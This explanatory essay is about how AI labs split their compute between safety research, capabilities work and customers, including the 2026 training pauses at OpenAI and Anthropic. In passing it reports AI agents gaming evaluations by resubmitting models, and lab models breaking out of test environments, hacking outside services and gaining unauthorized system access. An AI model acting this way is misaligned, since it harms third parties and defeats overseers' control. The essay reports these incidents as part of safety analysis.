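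Wen and colleagues tried to relieve the shortage of people with nine AI agents, each running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on the same problem as the Superalignment team's paper of December 2023. A weak model labels training data, sometimes wrongly, and the researcher has to find a way to train a stronger model on those labels without copying the mistakes. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

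gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (best possible result − weak model's result)

The best possible result here is the strong model's score when it is trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 80% with correct labels and 75% with a new method, the method recovers 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

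Two of the human authors tuned four existing methods for seven days and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. Compute and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, 1,000 agents working nonstop for a year would cost about $193 million. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. If it kept up that pace for a year, the 1,000 agents would account for at most about 1.6% of its R&D compute spending, which is close to the share of OpenAI's compute that the Superalignment team reportedly had.

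The cost was low because the models were small. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, and each training run took less than two hours. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the result improved by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not drawn enough information out of the larger model, and they had tried only one simple way of doing so. Finding out whether such methods work on large models will probably take more large-scale experiments, which cost much more.

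A later experiment needed even less compute per idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults in small models, such as deception and excessive agreement with users. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for up to 48 hours. Each method got about half an hour of training on a single Nvidia H200.

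Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,601 methods. Training that many at half an hour each would take about 800 GPU-hours, or $3,200 at $4 per GPU-hour. That is less compute than Hugging Face used for three of its small tests for SmolLM3. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, so 50 of them working for the full 48 hours would cost $9,600. The $3,200 leaves out the compute for testing the trained models, but running the agents may well have cost more than their experiments. Greenblatt had expected experiments to take at least five times as much compute as the AI researchers.

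The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, who were paid $150 an hour and had up to eight hours each to develop a proposal. The comparison favors the agents, because only they could test and revise their methods. Chen and colleagues also warn that picking the best of about 150 methods overstates how good that method is. They found cheating in 2.4% of cases, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, so a lab would also need people or more AI systems to check the work.

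One experiment was much closer to a real product. Over about 60 hours, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set, which contained only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Even for a large model, some useful safety experiments need little training data, but each still requires enough hardware to train and test the model.

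Harder problems could need far more compute. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them reliably. Suppose a dangerous behavior appears in one of every 1,000 two-day runs, and each run costs $192, at $4 an hour. Researchers would need 10,000 runs, costing $1.92 million, to see it about ten times. Repeating the measurement for each of 150 possible remedies would cost $288 million.

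How much compute a safety team can use therefore depends on the problems it chooses. A team that works on faults with good benchmarks could keep hundreds of agents busy on a tiny share of a large lab's compute. A team that studies rare failures or tries to map a whole model could use as much as the lab would give it. The Superalignment team planned to use vast compute once it had built automated researchers, so a small budget in its first year might have been reasonable if OpenAI had guaranteed a larger one later.

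### Safety compute at other labs

None of the large labs regularly publishes how much compute its safety researchers get. The most recent figure came from Anthropic in September 2026, when it dedicated 6% to 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Monitoring means watching what AI systems do, presumably with other AI systems, and is separate from research on making future models safer.

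The cost of monitoring also depends on what the 6% to 12% is a share of. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, 6% to 12% of the total would be about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion a year. But the phrase "depending on the task" suggests that the company may be measuring how much monitoring adds to the cost of each job. Scripps News reports that about 30,000 agents do research and engineering inside Anthropic at any time. If each costs $4 an hour, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, they cost about $1.05 billion a year, and 6% to 12% of that is $63 million to $126 million.

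Wen and colleagues' statement that people are the bottleneck is the closest thing to an assurance that Anthropic's alignment researchers have enough compute. They had just built a system for replacing human labor with compute, so they had a reason to stress the shortage of people. But they probably wouldn't have recommended running thousands of agents if they were struggling to get accelerators for their existing work.

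An OpenAI employee who posts as roon responded to the New Yorker investigation by calling the alignment team one of the company's "largest and most compute rich research programs". He is on the team, so he should know, but he gave no number and was defending his employer in public. The newsletter writer who quotes him accepts that OpenAI does a good deal of alignment work, but objects that it mostly concerns current and near-future models and doubts that it amounts to a serious plan for superintelligence. If roon is right, OpenAI's safety researchers have much more compute than they did in 2024, though the company's total compute has also grown enormously.

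No comparable figure or statement about safety compute appears to be public for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The accounts of refusals at Google come mainly from people who wanted to work on new abilities or unusual ideas, so they don't show whether its safety researchers fare better or worse than their colleagues.

Staff numbers are a little easier to estimate. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the research firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources in early 2026. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but declined to provide their own. Anthropic, where Glass.ai identified 119 people, said safety work was spread across all its key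 teams.

The share of a lab's staff who work on safety is a poor guide to the share of its compute that goes to safety. On the rough figures above, the Superalignment team had about 5% of OpenAI's researchers but 1.5% to 3% of its R&D compute. A safety team that runs hundreds of automated researchers could instead have few people and a lot of compute.

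## Proposals to disclose and reallocate compute, and the pauses of 2026

To find out whether a lab has spare compute, we would need to know how many of its accelerators are idle, how useful its least valuable jobs are, and which experiments are waiting to run. We could also learn a lot from what a lab does with the accelerators freed when some of its work suddenly stops. Labs publish very little of this information. A proposal from November 2026 would have them report regularly on how they use their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic also both paused some of their training during 2026, which provides a partial test.

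### A regular report on each lab's compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way for labs to prove that they have slowed AI development by moving compute from research on more capable models to other work. The method would also show outsiders how each lab divides its compute.

First, the lab would log every job in a database, recording the GPU-hours, the kind of chip, the time and who ran it. For research jobs, it would also record which code and data were used. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the results were later used in training. If an AI agent started a research job, the lab would record which agent, so that it could work out how much experiment compute its automated researchers already use.

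The lab would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It would also estimate its idle compute, meaning chips that are switched off or not in use. These include new racks that aren't running yet, machines that are down, and spares kept to replace broken ones.

Dean and Larsen give an example of the result, using made-up figures.

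| Use of compute | Share in the example |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers, where the lab also trains on the results | 2% |

The split between R&D and customers is close to the one in Anthropic's accounts for early 2026, but no large lab has published a figure for idle compute to compare with the 7%. If a lab had 7% idle and could use all of it for capabilities R&D, that work would get 11% more compute. The real gain would be smaller, because the lab needs some spares and will soon be using the new racks anyway.

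Every two weeks, for example, the lab would publish its split, its methods and an estimate of its error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had classified as outside capabilities research, chosen at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be picked. If capabilities projects misclassified into this group used a tenth of the group's compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If they used a fiftieth, the chance would be 45%.

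An outside auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would still allow too much misreporting to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the lab's total compute, the error could be nearly as large as the idle share in their example.

These reports would largely settle how labs divide their compute and put a rough limit on how much hardware could be idle. We would learn much less from them about the marginal value of compute. When researchers at Ai2 kept GPUs busy with jobs that did nothing, a report would have counted those jobs as R&D and made the cluster look full. To find that kind of waste, an auditor would also need to see which experiments were waiting and how the lab ranked them.

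Some labs may have to build much of the record-keeping from scratch. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but Gan notes that this figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week in 2026. If the same share applied to all of Anthropic's R&D compute in the first half of the year, at least $356 million of that compute went to safety.

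### Why safety research is hard to separate

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities work if it does anything to make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They acknowledge many borderline cases, but think the exact definition matters little as long as labs can't get large capability gains from compute they classify as something else.

Work at Anthropic in April 2026 shows why safety and capabilities research are hard to separate. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which models practice and are scored, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as being broken or letting a model pass by cheating. Fixing these environments makes a model less likely to learn to cheat, but probably also makes it better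 at real work. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, compute used for these repairs would count as capabilities R&D, so a lab could do a lot of useful safety work and still report using only a small share of its compute for safety.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, suggests a way to avoid most of this sorting. The US government would require labs to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions. If a lab used the 25% to improve its models' capabilities, it would supply all the compute while its competitors shared the benefit.

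However, publication could make the research less useful, because a lab might keep its best methods out of any experiment it had to publish. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if it all went to capabilities. The government would raise the minimum only if the research seemed to be improving safety without advancing capabilities too much.

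Limits like these would deliberately create a lot of spare research compute. In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab that has slowed down, capabilities R&D takes 20% of compute instead of 66%, while customers get 51%. (The 66% includes the 2% that serves customers and also feeds into training.) If the government lifted the limit, the lab could more than triple its compute for capabilities R&D with hardware it already had. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, which leaves 5% for capabilities, a return to 66% would be a thirteenfold increase. Customers would lose a lot of service.

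### What the law requires

Dean and Larsen suggest that labs first publish these reports as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires of large developers. They want reporting to move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a new regulation with real penalties, which implies that SB 53 does not itself require the reports.

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people who manage the most serious risks appropriate resources, including compute. But the code sets no minimum share, so a lab could satisfy it with 1% of its compute or with 20%.

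In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety research or who should give it up.

### Who should give up the compute

If a lab has no spare compute, extra safety research has to take accelerators from customers or from capability research. Gan built a mathematical model to compare these two sources. It covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms the top human experts at nearly everything. The lab starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. With that split, the period lasts 18 months and people have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI.

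The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving the compute reduces the speed to 71% of its original level. For small changes, this is equivalent to setting *a* to 0.5 in the standard model of research. Halving the share of the lab's compute that goes to research would delay the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because the lab's total compute doubles every six months and the delayed work would have more compute available.

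Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the initial learning needs no dedicated compute, since the lab also learns from the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns:

speed of safety learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% makes learning about 36% faster. Customers also get diminishing returns, so cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% reduces the value of the service they receive by 11.5%, the loss Gan allows in the main results.

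Moving compute to safety slows capability research if the compute comes from that research, but not if it comes from customers. The slowdown gives safety researchers more time but also keeps the lab exposed for longer at each level of danger. In Gan's main case, the extra time outweighs the longer exposure, so moving a small amount of compute to safety reduces danger by 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

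But slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when capability research is finished. If they could use all of that compute immediately, they would lose 68% more if compute were taken from research than if it were taken from them directly, so it would be better to take it from customers. If they could use none of it, they would lose 6% less if compute were taken from research, so it would be better to take some from research as well. Customers would lose the same amount either way if they would have 63.5% of the lab's compute after capability research ends.

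If customers pay and the lab keeps its compute shares constant, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the lab does most of the safety work early, starting with more than a third of its compute on safety and returning to 5% halfway through the growth in capability. If the initial chance is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

These percentages depend heavily on how Gan set up the model. The 75% and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and also supposed that regulation based on risk assessments could reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40%. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would have this effect, and set the productivity of safety research to match. Gan therefore assumed that safety research works quite well, so the model can't be evidence that it does. Gan also assumed that the danger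 ends when capability research ends. In a variant where the danger continues, a policy with fixed shares and the same limit on customers' losses leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%.

The choice between customers and research depends on how labs use compute, not on the initial chance of catastrophe. The elasticity in the table is the percentage by which research speeds up when its compute rises by 1%.

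| Assumption | Main case | Research should pay, however much compute customers could use | Customers should pay, even if they could use none of the freed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research's share of compute | 50% | above 64% | below 42% |
| Elasticity of research speed to compute | 0.5 | below 0.31 | above 0.85 |

If labs have spare compute, because they waste much of their research compute or use it for experiments of little value, losing some of it would hardly slow them. The elasticity would then be low, and safety research should get its compute from capability research. Labs' spending suggests an elasticity of around two-thirds, between the two limits.

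Gan argues that Anthropic is already above the 64% limit, because at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But the 73% includes free users and safety work. Without free users, the share was at least 66%, and subtracting 6% of that for safety leaves 62%, just below the limit. If serving free users cost nothing, the share after subtracting safety would be 69%. So Anthropic's accounts don't clearly show whether it is above the limit, even if we accept the rest of the model. The result also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, a rate Gan chose rather than estimated.

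The model assumes that every accelerator is used for research, safety work or serving customers until the end of the period, so it leaves out idle hardware. Raising safety's share from 5% to 14.8% takes another 9.8% of the lab's compute. If 7% were idle, as in Dean and Larsen's example, and the lab could use all of it, the idle chips would cover about 70% of the increase without taking compute from research or customers.

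### What the pauses could have shown

When a lab pauses some of its training, it can put the freed accelerators to several uses. We would learn something different from each about whether the lab had compute to spare.

| What the freed accelerators did | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Stood idle | Few worthwhile experiments were ready, or the lab could not switch to them in time |
| Ran other experiments | Researchers had more experiments than they had compute for |
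| Served customers | Managers thought customers were worth more than the waiting experiments |
| Ran safety work | Safety researchers had useful work waiting for compute |

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28.

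OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives those dates but doesn't say what the accelerators did in the meantime. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published five days later, gives a partial answer by tracking GPU allocation for a set of reinforcement learning jobs.

On July 20, OpenAI shut down a software service that its training depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. OpenAI doesn't say whether the freed accelerators stood idle or went to other work, such as serving customers. Some experiments continued on Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, and most of the GPUs in those experiments were used to test the new safety and security measures.

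The second change was on August 7, when OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence that it might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease.

Based on these percentages, for every 1,000 GPUs in the jobs that OpenAI analyzed before the restriction, about 255 were used for Astra-class models and 745 for other models. A week later, about 104 were used for Astra-class models and 873 for others. The total had fallen by only 23, or about 2%.

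This is the best public evidence of what a large lab does with research accelerators that suddenly become available. It suggests that OpenAI's researchers had other experiments to run and could start them within days, which fits the view that labs have more experiments to run than their compute allows. It also suggests that labs can easily move compute between teams, at least for similar work. OpenAI says its researchers reported finding other uses for the compute, and concludes that "compute remains valuable and flexible".

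Reinforcement learning had already fallen sharply after July 20, so work on other models might have been recovering in August even without the restriction on Astra. OpenAI says only that the pattern is "consistent with" researchers switching to other models. To tell whether the cause was recovery or switching, we would need to know how many GPUs the other models were using before July 20.

Even if researchers did switch, we don't know how useful their new experiments were, because OpenAI published the allocation but not the results. A team that unexpectedly gets GPUs may run whatever is ready. The new experiments were probably less useful than the Astra work, or managers would have run them first, but they could have been almost as useful or hardly useful at all.

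The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the figures as evidence that a safety restriction achieves little, since the compute was moved and kept running. That seems too harsh, because the aim was to put a dangerous model on more secure systems. But the figures do suggest that restricting one model will do little to slow a lab's research as a whole. To slow it, a government would have to limit the total compute for capabilities work, which Dean and Larsen's reports would measure.

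The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, despite the restrictions. AI agents probably helped, since by mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each day the research staff worked. OpenAI's total compute had also grown a lot since 2025, so we can't tell how many of the extra experiments came from using the same hardware better. The company says compute is one of the limits on its progress and may become more important as AI removes other bottlenecks.

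The new safeguards also use compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. If a training run used 1,000 GPUs to generate the model's attempts at tasks, OpenAI would need roughly 200 more to monitor those attempts. The company also moved safety and alignment jobs to the new secure systems first, so the researchers running those jobs could resume work on Astra sooner than some of their colleagues.

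OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and internal inference on its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It therefore freed accelerators but also cut researchers off from their most capable AI assistants. If some of those accelerators stood idle, researchers could have lacked either experiments to run or the AI labor to write and run them.

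During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, then fixed the flaws they found. These tests needed some compute, but neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports how much, or what OpenAI did with its other accelerators. A report every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose, would have shown whether OpenAI's idle share rose during those 11 days or its customers got more compute.

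### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also paused some work in the summer, after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. It stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a system to monitor them. By August 31, most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still on hold.

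Anthropic doesn't say how many accelerators this freed or how it then used them. It may have freed very few, because a lab that removes risky environments can keep training on the rest. Anthropic had customers waiting for more capacity in 2026, so it would have had a good use for any accelerators its researchers didn't need. If they stood idle anyway, that would be strong evidence that Anthropic couldn't easily move compute from research to customers.

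The company says much more about how it reassigned staff than about how it reallocated compute. In the spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) likewise describes the shift of resources in terms of staff, not accelerators.

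This was nearly the reverse of giving a lab extra researchers, because Anthropic had fewer people working on training while its hardware presumably stayed the same. If the remaining researchers kept all the accelerators busy with experiments as useful as before, compute was probably limiting Anthropic's research more than people were. If progress slowed roughly in line with the loss of staff, the lab was probably short of people, and more researchers could have put its existing accelerators to better use. Anthropic has the records to check this, but it hasn't published how many experiments its researchers ran in those months or what they learned.
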